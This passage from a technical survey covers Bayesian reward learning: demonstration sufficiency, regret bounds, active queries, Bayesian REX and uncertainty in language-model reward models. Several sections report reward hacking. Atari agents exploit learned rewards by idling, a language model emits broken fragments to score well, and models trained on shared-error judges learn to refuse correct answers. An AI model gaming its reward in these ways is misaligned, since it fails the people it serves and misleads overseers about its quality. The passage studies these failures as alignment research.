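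The older bounds draw less information from each demonstration because they rest on weaker assumptions about the person. They use a demonstration only as a sample of which features the person encounters, and then allow for the worst possible weights. They need no prior and no value of $\beta$. Even if the demonstrator is clumsy, they guarantee performance close to the demonstrator's, though that may be far from optimal. The Bayesian bound treats every action as a choice over all the alternatives available at that moment, so a few actions can be enough. That extra information comes from the softmax model, so the bound's 95% figure is only as reliable as the model's description of the person.

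## Deciding whether the feedback is sufficient and what to ask for next

A robot can use its bound on regret to decide whether to ask for another demonstration or start work. Trinh and colleagues express that decision as a condition, *demonstration sufficiency*. The teacher chooses a regret limit $\varepsilon$ and a confidence level $\alpha$, and the demonstrations $D$ are sufficient when

$$P\big(\text{regret}(\pi, R^{*}) \le \varepsilon \mid D\big) \ge \alpha$$

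To test the condition, the robot checks whether the value-at-risk of the normalised regret under its posterior, including the allowance for limited samples, is at most $\varepsilon$.

The check creates a loop:

1. The person gives one demonstration, which in the discrete tasks is a single action in a single state, and the robot updates its posterior.
2. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and plans the best policy for the most probable one.
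3. It calculates the regret of that policy under every sample and takes the bound.
4. If the bound is above $\varepsilon$, it asks for another demonstration. Otherwise it announces that it has enough.

The paper illustrates this with a small grid in which white cells carry a small penalty and red cells a large one. After two demonstrations, the robot has little evidence about how the two penalties compare, so it asks for more, and it stops asking after four.

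Whether demonstrations are sufficient depends partly on which policy the robot plans to follow. Suppose the owner in the gravel example would accept a loss of up to 6 points. Crossing the gravel is best under the most probable reward function, but it has a 30% chance of losing 24 points, so a robot planning to cross would have to ask for more demonstrations. The paved route never loses more than 6 points, so the same demonstrations are sufficient for that policy. A robot that looked for the policy with the lowest bound on loss could therefore sometimes stop asking for demonstrations sooner.

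Checking after every demonstration adds a small risk of stopping too early, because the robot stops the first time the bound drops below the limit. At each check, there is up to a 5% chance that an unlucky set of samples makes the bound too low. Over ten independent checks, the chance of at least one underestimate could reach 40%. Most underestimates would be too small to matter, and drawing more samples shrinks them further.

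### What the limit and the confidence level cost

Trinh and colleagues let the robot's teacher choose both settings and say the choice should depend on how risky the environment is. With a looser regret limit, the teacher spends less time and the robot can start earlier, but its policy may be noticeably worse than the best one. They tested limits from 0.1 to 0.5 and considered anything higher unreasonable, since 0.5 already permits half the loss of acting at random.

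Raising the confidence level makes the robot take less probable reward functions into account. In the earlier example of two routes, a robot that required 90% confidence would stop after two demonstrations of the long route, one that required 95% after three, and one that required 99% after four. The policy would be the same each time, so the extra demonstrations would only lower the risk of being wrong.

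A percentage is easier to choose than a number of points, but choosing one still takes judgement. If random behaviour would wreck the robot within a minute, even a tenth of that loss may be too much.

### Two simpler stopping rules

For comparison, Trinh and colleagues adapted two stopping rules from ordinary machine learning. Under the *convergence* rule, the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for a set number of consecutive demonstrations. Under the *validation-set* rule, it sets aside some demonstrations, such as every third, fifth or seventh, and stops when its policy chooses the demonstrated action in all of them.

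A policy can stop changing while it is still wrong. If the owner of the gravel robot gives a hundred demonstrations on the patio, the policy will soon settle, but the robot will have learned nothing about gravel. Trinh and colleagues likewise note that a settled policy may only mean that recent demonstrations all conveyed similar information. The convergence rule can also make a robot ask for demonstrations it doesn't need. This happened in tasks with continuous states, because the most probable reward function varied widely from one demonstration to the next.

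Held-out demonstrations are a better test because they show whether the policy works on examples it did not learn from. But if the robot sets aside one demonstration in five, a fifth of the teacher's effort contributes nothing to learning. The rule also requires an exact match, so choosing a different but equally good move counts as a failure, just as moving into lava would.

People's mistakes make the exact match harder still. In the user study, 14% of the demonstrations in the grid task were not optimal. At that rate, the chance that five held-out demonstrations are all optimal is 47%. If any of them is not, the robot has to reproduce the mistake before it may stop. With a single held-out demonstration, the test is very weak, because a robot that picked one of four moves at random would pass a quarter of the time.

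### Results in four simulated tasks

Trinh and colleagues compared the three rules in two discrete and two continuous tasks. The discrete tasks were a gridworld with a goal and four kinds of cell, and a looping road with traffic and off-road patches. The continuous tasks were Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and Lavaworld, in which a robot must reach a goal smoothly without entering a lava pit. They generated many random versions of each task and ran all three rules on the same versions. The simulated teacher picked a state at random and showed the best action there, or the best path from there in the continuous tasks.

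The regret rule ran at 95% confidence. For each simpler rule, the researchers tried five settings and kept the two with the best balance of accuracy and effort. This selection favours the simpler rules, because a robot with a new task would not know in advance which setting suits that task.

They measured accuracy with the *F1 score*, which combines correct stops (TP), premature stops (FP) and cases where the policy was already good enough but the robot did not stop (FN):

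$$F1 = \frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}(FP + FN)}$$

A perfect score is 1. The formula gives premature and missed stops equal weight. With 90 correct stops, ten errors of either kind lower the score to 0.95. In practice, a premature stop puts a poor policy into use, while a missed one wastes some of the teacher's time.

In the discrete tasks, the regret rule scored close to 1.00 at every limit and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation-set rule. Its F1 scores were significantly higher than the convergence rule's but not significantly different from the validation-set rule's ($p \approx 1$), so the statistical tests support a weaker claim about its accuracy than the averages suggest. Trinh and colleagues call their hypothesis that the rule would be more accurate only partly supported.

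The regret rule's clearer advantage was in the number of demonstrations it needed. It needed significantly fewer than the validation-set rule in both discrete and continuous tasks, and fewer than the convergence rule in the continuous ones. In the discrete tasks the convergence rule needed fewer than the regret rule, by a median of 12%, but it was often wrong when it stopped.

In a smaller experiment, the teacher gave either only informative demonstrations or only ambiguous ones, which were correct but either repeated earlier demonstrations or fitted many different objectives. The robot requested more demonstrations when they were ambiguous. A rule that only counted demonstrations could not make that adjustment.

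### Eleven people as teachers

The simulated teachers in the main comparison were never wrong and never chose which example to give. The user study had 11 participants, aged 18 to 55, from a university campus. Each taught the robot six times through an online interface, using each stopping rule once in the gridworld and once in the driving task, without knowing which rule was running. They received a set of rewards to teach in the gridworld and wrote their own in the driving task. The regret limit was 0.3 and the confidence level was 95%.

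| Task and measure | Regret rule | Convergence | Validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Gridworld: rating of the policy (1 to 5) | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating of the policy (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed fewer demonstrations than either of the other rules in both tasks, and these differences were statistically significant. The differences in participants' ratings of the policies were not, with $p$ between 0.05 and 0.1. Trinh and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the rating scale in different ways, but the small number of participants is at least as likely an explanation. The study does not establish whether people preferred the regret rule's policies or liked all three equally.

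The study also does not report how often the robot was right to stop. The researchers knew the rewards each participant was trying to teach, so they could have calculated the true regret of every final policy, but they published results only for effort and ratings.

With the same regret limit, participants gave over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teacher. Trinh and colleagues think this is because people chose informative examples, while the simulation chose at random. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) shows how much that choice can matter. In a grid of six cells, one of them grey, a demonstration that starts in the wrong place leaves it possible that grey cells are no worse than white ones. A single demonstration starting in the top right corner narrows the possible rewards as far as seeing the entire optimal policy would.

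Trinh and colleagues did not test a physical robot. They say that deploying the algorithm would only require adding it to a robot's existing software, provided that the robot uses the same features as its teacher, can translate what the teacher does into its own states and actions, and can plan for a given reward function. They also acknowledge that repeating the sampling after every demonstration takes a lot of time and computation.

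### Improving on a policy the robot already has

Sometimes a robot arrives with a default policy that is safe but mediocre, and the owner only wants to know whether the newly learned policy is better. For such cases Trinh and colleagues propose a second definition of sufficiency, based on percent improvement over the baseline policy:

$$\text{PIOB}(\pi, \pi_{\text{base}}, R) = \frac{V_R^{\pi} - V_R^{\pi_{\text{base}}}}{V_R^{\pi_{\text{base}}}}$$

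The robot calculates its improvement over the baseline for each sampled reward function, then finds a lower bound that the improvement probably exceeds. It stops when that bound passes the improvement the owner asked for. In the discrete tasks, the F1 score was 1.00 for a required improvement of 20%, 0.97 for 40% and 0.95 for 60%. In the continuous tasks, it was 0.99 throughout. The score fell because some robots had reached the target while their lower bound was still below it. If the baseline is already close to the best possible policy, a large percentage improvement may be impossible, and the robot would keep asking for feedback indefinitely.

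The formula works only if the baseline's value is positive. At zero it is undefined, and just above zero it turns a trivial gain into an enormous percentage. Below zero its sign is wrong. Suppose the owner's penalty for gravel is 5 points per step, so that crossing scores −40 and going round scores −16. If the baseline crosses the gravel and the new policy goes round it, the owner gains 24 points, but the formula gives

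$$\frac{-16 - (-40)}{-40} = -0.6$$

which is a 60% deterioration. If the robot instead abandons the paved route for the gravel, the formula gives an improvement of 150%, and the stopping rule would accept the worse policy.

Negative values are common, since many tasks penalise every step. A baseline whose true value is positive may still have a negative value under some of the sampled reward functions, and those samples would distort the bound. The high F1 scores are weak evidence against this problem, because the paper defines the true improvement with the same formula.

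Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline would correct the sign but not the problem at zero. A safer measure would divide the gain by the gap between the best policy and a random one, as normalised regret does:

$$\frac{V_R^{\pi} - V_R^{\pi_{\text{base}}}}{V_R^{*} - V_R^{\text{rand}}} = \text{nEVD}(\pi_{\text{base}}, R) - \text{nEVD}(\pi, R)$$

This is how much the new policy reduces normalised regret. It keeps the right sign, and adding a constant to every return does not change it.

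### Asking about the riskiest state

A robot that needs more evidence can also choose where to get it. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that it ask about the state where its policy might cost the most. Trinh and colleagues use the same rule:

$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s}\; \nu_\alpha\big(V_R^{*}(s) - V_R^{\pi}(s)\big)$$

For every state $s$, the robot calculates the regret of starting there under each sampled reward function, then takes the value-at-risk of those regrets. It asks the person what they would do in the state with the highest value-at-risk. The earlier paper already included a stopping rule based on performance, which qualifies Trinh and colleagues' statement that they were, to their knowledge, the first to study demonstration sufficiency.

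Compared with demonstrations in random states, active queries reduced the share of states needed by about 13% in the two discrete tasks, under both definitions of sufficiency, with no loss of accuracy. Human teachers had already achieved a much larger reduction by choosing their own examples, and Trinh and colleagues did not test whether the robot's questions would help these teachers further. They also leave continuous tasks, where the robot can't compare every state, to future work.

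The state with the highest regret is not always the best one to ask about. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with two decisions in a row. In each, one action earns points and the other loses the same number, which is 2 for the first decision and 10 for the second. The robot knows these amounts but not which action earns the points.

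A wrong choice loses 4 points in the first decision and 20 in the second. From the first state, the robot also faces the second decision one step later, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its worst regret is $4 + 0.9 \times 20 = 22$ points, compared with 20 from the second state. Under the value-at-risk rule, the robot therefore asks about the first decision, although most of the possible loss comes from the second.

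If the robot is equally likely to start in either state, its expected regret is 10.5 points. (The formula in the paper's appendix would give 15 because of an arithmetic error.) A clear answer about the first decision lowers it to 9.5, while a clear answer about the second lowers it to 1. The problem disappears if the person continues the demonstration through both decisions, or if the robot uses *immediate regret*, the loss from its next action alone, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. This measure assigns each loss to the decision that causes it.

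Bajgar and colleagues still consider the value-at-risk rule a strong option. On eight-by-eight grids where the robot could start anywhere, it did roughly as well as their own methods. On ten-by-ten grids with only two possible starting cells, it did worse than a method that weighted immediate regret by how often the robot's policy visits each state, which reached zero true regret by the fiftieth question. Without the weighting, that method did no better than the value-at-risk rule, so the gain came from ignoring parts of the grid the robot would rarely visit.

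### Uncertainty that does not affect the choice

A robot could instead use its remaining uncertainty about the reward function to choose questions and decide when to stop. *Entropy* measures the spread of a probability distribution, and a question's *expected information gain* is the average amount by which the answer would reduce the entropy. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) uses information gain to choose questions and derives a stopping condition under which the robot asks only while a question's expected value outweighs its burden, such as the time a person needs to answer.

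A robot that weighs the information it would gain from a question against the burden of asking will stop when further questions aren't worthwhile, even if its policy might still be bad. Under demonstration sufficiency, the robot continues until it meets the regret limit, regardless of how much of the teacher's time that takes.

More information about rewards doesn't always improve behaviour. The gravel robot should take the paved route whenever the owner's penalty is above 1 point per step, because crossing the gravel then loses more than 16 points. If the robot knows only that the penalty is between 5 and 50, it is very uncertain about the reward but has zero regret if it takes the paved route. If it knows that the penalty is between 0.9 and 1.1, it can't tell which route is better, but it would lose at most 0.6 points by choosing the wrong one. A regret rule with a limit of 1 point would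 let the robot stop asking for feedback in both cases.

The risk can also be large when uncertainty is low. Suppose the robot assigns a 94% probability to the owner not minding gravel and a 6% probability to a penalty of 100 points per step on it. The entropy is only about a third of what it would be if the two were equally likely, yet crossing the gravel has a 6% chance of losing 594 points. The 95% value-at-risk reflects this loss because it leaves out only the worst 5% of outcomes.

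Bajgar and colleagues give an example of a question wasted on uncertainty that doesn't affect the robot's choice. In one state, the first action is worth either 5 or 7 points and the second is worth 1, so the first is better either way. In another state, each of two actions is probably worth 3 points but has a 10% chance of being worth only 2, so there is a 9% chance that the robot will choose the worse one. An older rule has the robot ask about the state where it is most uncertain about the probabilities of the expert's actions. This rule picks the first state, which has an entropy of 1, over the second, which has an entropy of 0.86.

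An agent that chooses its questions only by how unpredictable the person's next action is can get stuck. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. A person has no reason to prefer any action there, so their choice is completely unpredictable, and the agent asks about the jail every time without learning anything. Choosing by true information gain avoids this problem because it counts only the unpredictability that an answer would help to explain. In the same grid, both information-gain methods that Bajgar and colleagues propose found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

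Stopping when the remaining uncertainty is small has a similar weakness. Brown and Niekum examined an algorithm by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes that selects teaching examples until the volume of reward functions consistent with them falls below a threshold. A small volume doesn't guarantee a small loss, so someone has to tune the threshold for every task. If it is too low, the algorithm never stops, and if it is too high, the examples may be too few to teach the task. Showing two equally good actions in the same state can even reduce the volume to zero at once. It implies that their values are exactly equal, and the reward functions that satisfy this equality have no volume, just as a sheet of zero thickness has none. The algorithm then stops, even if it has shown little about the rest of the task.

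Information gain is still useful for choosing questions if the information concerns regret. In Bajgar and colleagues' main method, *PAC-EIG*, the robot asks for the demonstration that should reveal most about whether each of its actions is correct, nearly correct or wrong. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that regret stays below a limit with a chosen probability. This is the sufficiency condition in unnormalised form. They prove that the robot can expect to reach it after a finite number of questions, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes, provided the person follows the softmax model and the robot knows their $\beta$.

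The proof does not give a realistic estimate of how many questions the agent needs to ask. For a grid of 64 cells with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, $\beta = 2$, a regret limit of 0.1 and a 90% confidence level, the formula allows about 2.4 trillion questions. In the experiments with two starting cells, where $\beta$ was 4, the weighted version of the method met the same regret limit and confidence level within 50 questions.

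Whether a robot should learn about rewards or regret also depends on how widely it will operate. In the grids where it could start anywhere, questions chosen to reveal the reward did about as well as those chosen to reveal regret. The two approaches performed differently in the grids with two starting cells, where much of the reward function had no effect on what the robot would do.

### A sufficiency test on a physical robot

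Das, Patankar and colleagues (2024), in *Screw Geometry Meets Bandits*, applied a different sufficiency test to a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. A person guided the arm by hand through pouring or scooping, and the robot had to work out whether it could repeat the task with the bowl elsewhere on the table. It divided the work area into 16 regions and drew random bowl positions in each. For each position, it checked in simulation whether it could adapt one of its demonstrations without exceeding its joint limits. If too many attempts failed, it asked for a demonstration in the region with the highest failure rate.

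With a required success rate of 95% in every region and a confidence level of 95%, the robot needed two demonstrations for pouring and four for scooping. In repeated simulations that drew on a stock of recorded demonstrations, it never needed more than seven. By the paper's formula, reaching that confidence level required about 32,000 simulated attempts per region after every new demonstration.

The test counts an attempt as successful if the robot can find a feasible motion. It assumes that the demonstrated motion contains the constraints that matter, such as keeping a cup level, and that the planner preserves them. The robot therefore assesses its competence across the table but does not estimate its regret under an unknown reward. In the physical trials, Das and colleagues chose positions where planning had already succeeded in simulation, and none of the resulting motions exceeded a joint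 limit. The trials confirm that the simulated plans work on the real arm, but not that 95% of all positions would succeed.

Das and colleagues also found that a high average can hide poor performance in one area. When the robot treated the whole table as one region, two demonstrations gave it an overall success rate of 95%, but it succeeded only 60% of the time in one corner. The regret condition can have the same fault because it averages over the robot's possible starting states. A policy can therefore meet the limit and still do badly from a starting state that seldom occurs.

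## Extending the method to images, preferences and language models

The robots in the previous sections could quickly find the best policy for any reward function because their worlds were small. With images or text, this planning takes far longer. The basic method must repeat it for every sampled reward function, since both the likelihood and the regret depend on the best policy. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one sample for an Atari video game takes more than 10 hours of training on a graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century. The paper's method, *Bayesian Reward Extrapolation* (Bayesian REX), draws that many in about five minutes on a laptop. Several later methods for language models use the same design.

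### Preferences in place of actions

Bayesian REX learns from preferences between whole runs instead of from single actions. Let $\tau$ be a recorded run and $R(\tau)$ its total reward. The *Bradley–Terry* model gives the probability that a person prefers run $\tau_j$ to run $\tau_i$:

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

This is the softmax model with two options, but it uses the returns of recorded runs instead of Q-values. Computing Q-values requires planning, whereas the return of a recorded run is only the sum of its rewards.

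Suppose the owner of the gravel robot watches one run across the gravel and one along the path, and prefers the path. The path run scores −16, and the gravel run scores −10 if the owner doesn't mind gravel or −40 if the penalty is 5 points per step on gravel. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives this preference a probability of 0.2% in the first case and almost 100% in the second. If the robot began with a 30% probability that the penalty was 5, it would raise that probability to 99.4%.

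A preference usually carries less information than an optimal demonstration, because it compares a run with only one alternative. Brown and colleagues measured the difference in 100 random grids of 36 cells. Bayesian REX produced policies with an average regret of 1.78 from two ranked runs, while standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning achieved 0.04 from two optimal demonstrations. With ten of each, both methods averaged about 0.02. The ranked runs came from an agent that moved at random, so a person who can't do a task well could still teach it by ranking poor attempts. When both methods received only optimal demonstrations, which Bayesian REX assumed were better than random runs, the standard method did better (0.006 against 0.034 with thirty demonstrations).

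### From screen images to a posterior

For Atari games, the method has five steps:

1. Collect twelve demonstrations and rank them, which gives 66 pairwise preferences. In the experiments, the demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing agents and the ranking came from the game score, which the researchers hid from the learner.
2. Train a neural network to summarise four successive screen images in 64 numbers. The training tasks include predicting which action came between two images, estimating how much time separates them, reconstructing the images, and predicting which of two excerpts comes from the higher-ranked demonstration.
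3. Freeze the network and use the 64 numbers as features, so that $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$.
4. Add up the features over each demonstration once and store the totals, $\Phi_\tau$. The return of a demonstration is then $w \cdot \Phi_\tau$ for any weights $w$.
5. Sample the weights with MCMC. Each step requires only multiplying the proposed weights by the twelve stored totals and checking the results against the preferences.

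To evaluate each policy, the researchers ran it 100 times, averaged its feature totals and multiplied the averages by every sampled set of weights. This gave a distribution of predicted returns, from which they reported the average and the 5th percentile. The 5th percentile is a value-at-risk measure, taken from the low end because low returns are bad.

These values are returns, and to compute regret the agent would also need the best possible return under each sampled reward function, which it would have to plan again to find. Bayesian REX can therefore rank policies or estimate improvement over a baseline, but it does not provide the regret bound that demonstration sufficiency requires.

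### Policies that exploit the learned reward

Agents trained on the learned rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games that Brown and colleagues tried. In Breakout, they scored about 390 points, against 32 for the best demonstration.

To test whether the posterior could be used to evaluate policies, the researchers trained an agent on the true score and saved it at four stages. In Beam Rider, ranking the four versions by either the average or the 5th percentile gave the correct order. They then added a policy that does nothing. In some games an idle player survives for a very long time, so a learned reward that gives even a tiny positive amount per step can add up to a high return.

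| Game | Policy | True score | Average predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Most trained of the four | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | Most trained of the four | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest | Most trained of the four | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

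The idle policy had the highest average predicted return in all three games. In Beam Rider, it earned about a nineteenth as much predicted reward per step as the most trained policy, but its runs lasted 34 times as long. The 5th percentile of predicted return revealed the problem there because some of the sampled reward functions gave idling a negative score, which added up over nearly 100,000 steps. In Seaquest, at least 95% of the sampled reward functions gave idling a high return, so the 5th percentile was also misleading. A worst-case bound can reveal an exploit only if enough of the sampled reward functions give it a low return.

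The error in Breakout was different. The agent trained on the most probable reward function scored 401 points, but its 5th percentile was −370.2, the lowest of any policy. Brown and colleagues suggest that this was because its play differed too much from the demonstrations, none of which had reached the upper layers of bricks. A good policy may therefore receive a low bound because it is unfamiliar.

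More feedback corrected both errors, though someone still had to notice the exploit and rank it. After the researchers ranked one run from this agent above the original Breakout demonstrations and one idle run below them, the 5th percentile changed to 289.1 for this agent and −13.5 for the idle policy. In Seaquest, ranking a single excerpt of idle play lowered the idle policy's 5th percentile to −578.2.

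In a comparison reported in the paper's appendix, two agents played 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, one trained on the true score and one on the learned reward. The first scored 2,135 points and the second 649. Yet the posterior gave the second agent a predicted return of 68.1 and a 5th percentile of 38.1, against 36.7 and 19.5 for the first. If the second agent had used this posterior to judge itself, it would have rated its own policy nearly twice as highly as the first agent's, which scored more than three times as many points. This is a risk whenever an agent trains on a learned reward and then checks the result with the same posterior, because training favours behaviour whose return the learned reward overestimates.

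Brown and colleagues state that their bounds hold only if the features are good, the preferences are accurate and the sampling has converged. They leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

### The same design on language models

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, and developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a network that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model normally gives each answer a single score, with no indication of how uncertain that score is.

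*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds an estimate of reward uncertainty in much the same way as Bayesian REX. It freezes a language model and computes a posterior over only the roughly 512 parameters in the reward model's last layer. It uses a *Laplace approximation* instead of sampling, finding the most probable weights and fitting a bell curve around them. The system then uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask people for.

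Learning the rewards and the Q-values together also avoids repeated planning. *X-KD* (2026), a paper on training one language model from another, describes a method called AVRIL that does this. One network outputs a distribution over rewards, another outputs Q-values, and a term in the training objective keeps the two consistent.

### Auditing a language model's objective

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to work out what objective a language model had acquired in training. They trained seven models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, to avoid toxic language, using an existing toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs, and could check the result because they had chosen the reward themselves.

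Treating each completion as a single decision avoided the planning problem. The prompt is the state, the completion is the action, and there are no later steps. The audit has three stages.

To infer a posterior over rewards, the researchers collected two completions of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each prompt, one from the model before detoxification training and one from the model after it. They assumed that the trained model's completion usually had the higher reward and applied the Bradley–Terry model. The reward was a weighted sum of features, which were the language model's internal activations averaged over the text.

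The evaluation used the average reward function of the posterior. This function scored the trained model's completion higher in 75% of pairs for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and in 77% for the 8-billion one. *AUROC* measures how well the function separates toxic from non-toxic texts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen non-toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen toxic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.83 for the smaller model and 0.92 for the larger. In a second task, where the training reward was for helpfulness, accuracy on pairs was about 73% for both models and AUROC was 0.70.

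The researchers divided the pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The posterior narrowed after every round, which they interpret as evidence that fewer reward functions remained plausible. They would treat any widening as a sign of conflicting data. But with the Bradley–Terry likelihood and a Gaussian posterior, every pair narrows the posterior whichever completion wins, even if the pair contradicts earlier ones. The narrowing therefore can't show whether the inferred objective is right.

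In their other, more informative diagnostic, they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested which signals could identify the resulting completions. The toxicity classifier's scores were close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.58. The average inferred reward reached 0.63 to 0.71, and the variance of the reward across the posterior reached 0.86 to 0.88.

The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with the distance between a text and the training data. Much of this correlation arises because the variance of a linear reward grows with the square of the feature values. The variance can therefore identify unfamiliar text, but it may stay low when the inferred reward is wrong about familiar text.

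In the last stage, the researchers trained the original model on the average inferred reward. With the posteriors from rounds two to five, toxicity fell about as much as with the true classifier. With the posterior from round one, the model exploited the reward by producing broken fragments such as "Edit. And". In a separate comparison, a single round of inference was right on 76% of pairs and five rounds were right on 75%, so accuracy on pairs would have given little warning of this failure.

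### What a model would need to audit itself

The Alignment Auditor is a tool for outsiders, who choose the prompts, collect completions from before and after training, and read the model's internal activations. Its posterior describes the reward that explains the model's behaviour, which may not be the one its developers intended. If a model applied the method to its own outputs, it would learn what it tends to do. Its behaviour would look good under the inferred reward, just as a robot has zero regret under its own best guess of the reward.

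To assess itself against the intended objective, a model would need pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. It could then generate several answers to a prompt and compare its usual answer with the best of them under each sampled reward function. This would estimate regret without planning, but the estimate would be too low if none of the alternatives was good.

The model would also need access to its own activations, or another model's, to use as features. The final stage would have to be replaced because in practice there is no true reward to compare against. Instead, developers could train a copy of the model on the inferred reward and ask people to rate the copy's answers.

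### How reward models produce a spread of scores

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. In an *ensemble*, developers train several networks, or several small output layers on top of one network, from different random starting points. Each scores the same answer, and the standard deviation of the scores measures the uncertainty. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs one network several times, switching off random parts of it each time.

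The *Bayesian linear head* is close to the design of Bayesian REX, with a Laplace approximation in place of MCMC. For an answer with features $z$, its uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

The matrix $H$ combines the prior with a record of how the answers in the training pairs differed. If the two answers in each pair never differed in some feature, the uncertainty about that feature's weight stays as large as in the prior.

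The comparison covered models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 preferences. The Bayesian linear head performed best in most settings but worse than an ensemble on one dataset. The choice of starting model had more effect than the choice of method, and methods that kept the language model frozen did much better if it had already been trained to score answers. Gains diminished as models grew larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They did not test whether any of these estimates prevents a language model from exploiting its reward.

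The Atari experiments by Brown and colleagues provide some evidence on that question, because they also tested an ensemble of five networks and a version with dropout. Dropout gave the idle policy a higher 5th percentile than any of the four partly trained policies in Breakout, Seaquest and Enduro. The ensemble gave the idle policy a lower 5th percentile than those policies in all five games, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed. But in Seaquest the ensemble also rated the weakest of the four as the best.

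### Why agreement is weak evidence

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave noticeably different scores to the same short answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be meaningless, because preferences determine only the differences between a model's scores. Adding 3 points to every score a model gives would not change the preferences it predicts. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the training objective that keeps each model's scores centred on zero.

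Banerjee and colleagues use the spread to make training more cautious, penalising a language model more heavily for changing its behaviour where the reward models disagree. In a simulated choice between three options, ignoring the uncertainty gave a 39% chance of a worse policy than the starting one. Taking it into account reduced the chance to 0.15%. However, their mathematical model assumes that errors in the estimated rewards average zero and are independent from one answer to another.

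Reward models trained on the same data can also share an error. For a given answer, write the score from model $k$ as

$$\hat{r}_k = r^{*} + b + e_k$$

where $r^{*}$ is the true reward, $b$ is an error that all the models share and $e_k$ is the error specific to model $k$. The spread between the models depends only on $e_k$. Averaging ten models with independent errors shrinks that part to about a third of its usual size but leaves $b$ unchanged. If $b$ is 2 points and the individual errors are typically half a point, the models will agree closely and all be wrong by about 2 points. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes that disagreement carries information about errors specific to each judge but none about an error they all share.

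The models are likely to share errors because they learn from the same comparisons, including their gaps and human mistakes. If ten networks learn from demonstrations on a patio, they may all treat gravel as harmless, and their agreement would not show what the owner wants. The usual training method also discards information about how close a choice was. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that this method gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label.

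Averaging reward models still reduces the errors that differ between them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward, and uses this to explain why ensembles reduce exploitation. In *Helping or Herding*, Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in the final training on preferences. Even these ensembles did not eliminate exploitation, because all their members made similar errors.

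More recent experiments with language models as judges had similar results. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that if a judge underrates a certain kind of correct answer, a model trained on its scores learns to refuse to give such answers, and that using several judges does not correct an error they share. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of models judged another model's solutions to school mathematics problems, and their combined verdict served as its reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge.

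## How the assessment fails when the agent's model of the human is wrong

A Bayesian robot spreads its probability over the reward functions it can represent. The probabilities add up to 1 even if every candidate is wrong, so a wrong candidate can still look plausible. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot uses a person's input to work out which candidate is correct without checking whether any of them is.

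Researchers call a mismatch between reality and an agent's assumptions *misspecification*. The agent may lack a feature the person cares about, overestimate how reliably the person chooses, or assume the person saw something they did not. Its regret bound can then be too low even if it calculated the bound correctly, and further demonstrations may only make it more certain of the wrong answer.

### A carpet the robot does not represent

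In the earlier two-route example, a robot learned from three demonstrations to take a long route with a penalty of 6 points instead of a short one with a penalty of $2 + r$, where $r$ is the penalty for a strip of gravel on that route. Suppose the person hardly minds gravel, so the true value is $r = 1$. The short route also crosses a carpet that the person wants to keep clean, which adds 9 points. This brings the short route's true penalty to 12 points, so the person chooses the long route 99.8% of the time.

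The robot has no feature for carpet, so it can explain the person's choices only by the gravel. Its calculation is the same as before, so after three demonstrations it is 98% certain that the penalty is the most severe one, $r = 10$. After ten demonstrations, it is 99.9998% certain and gives the true penalty a probability of about one in 17 trillion.

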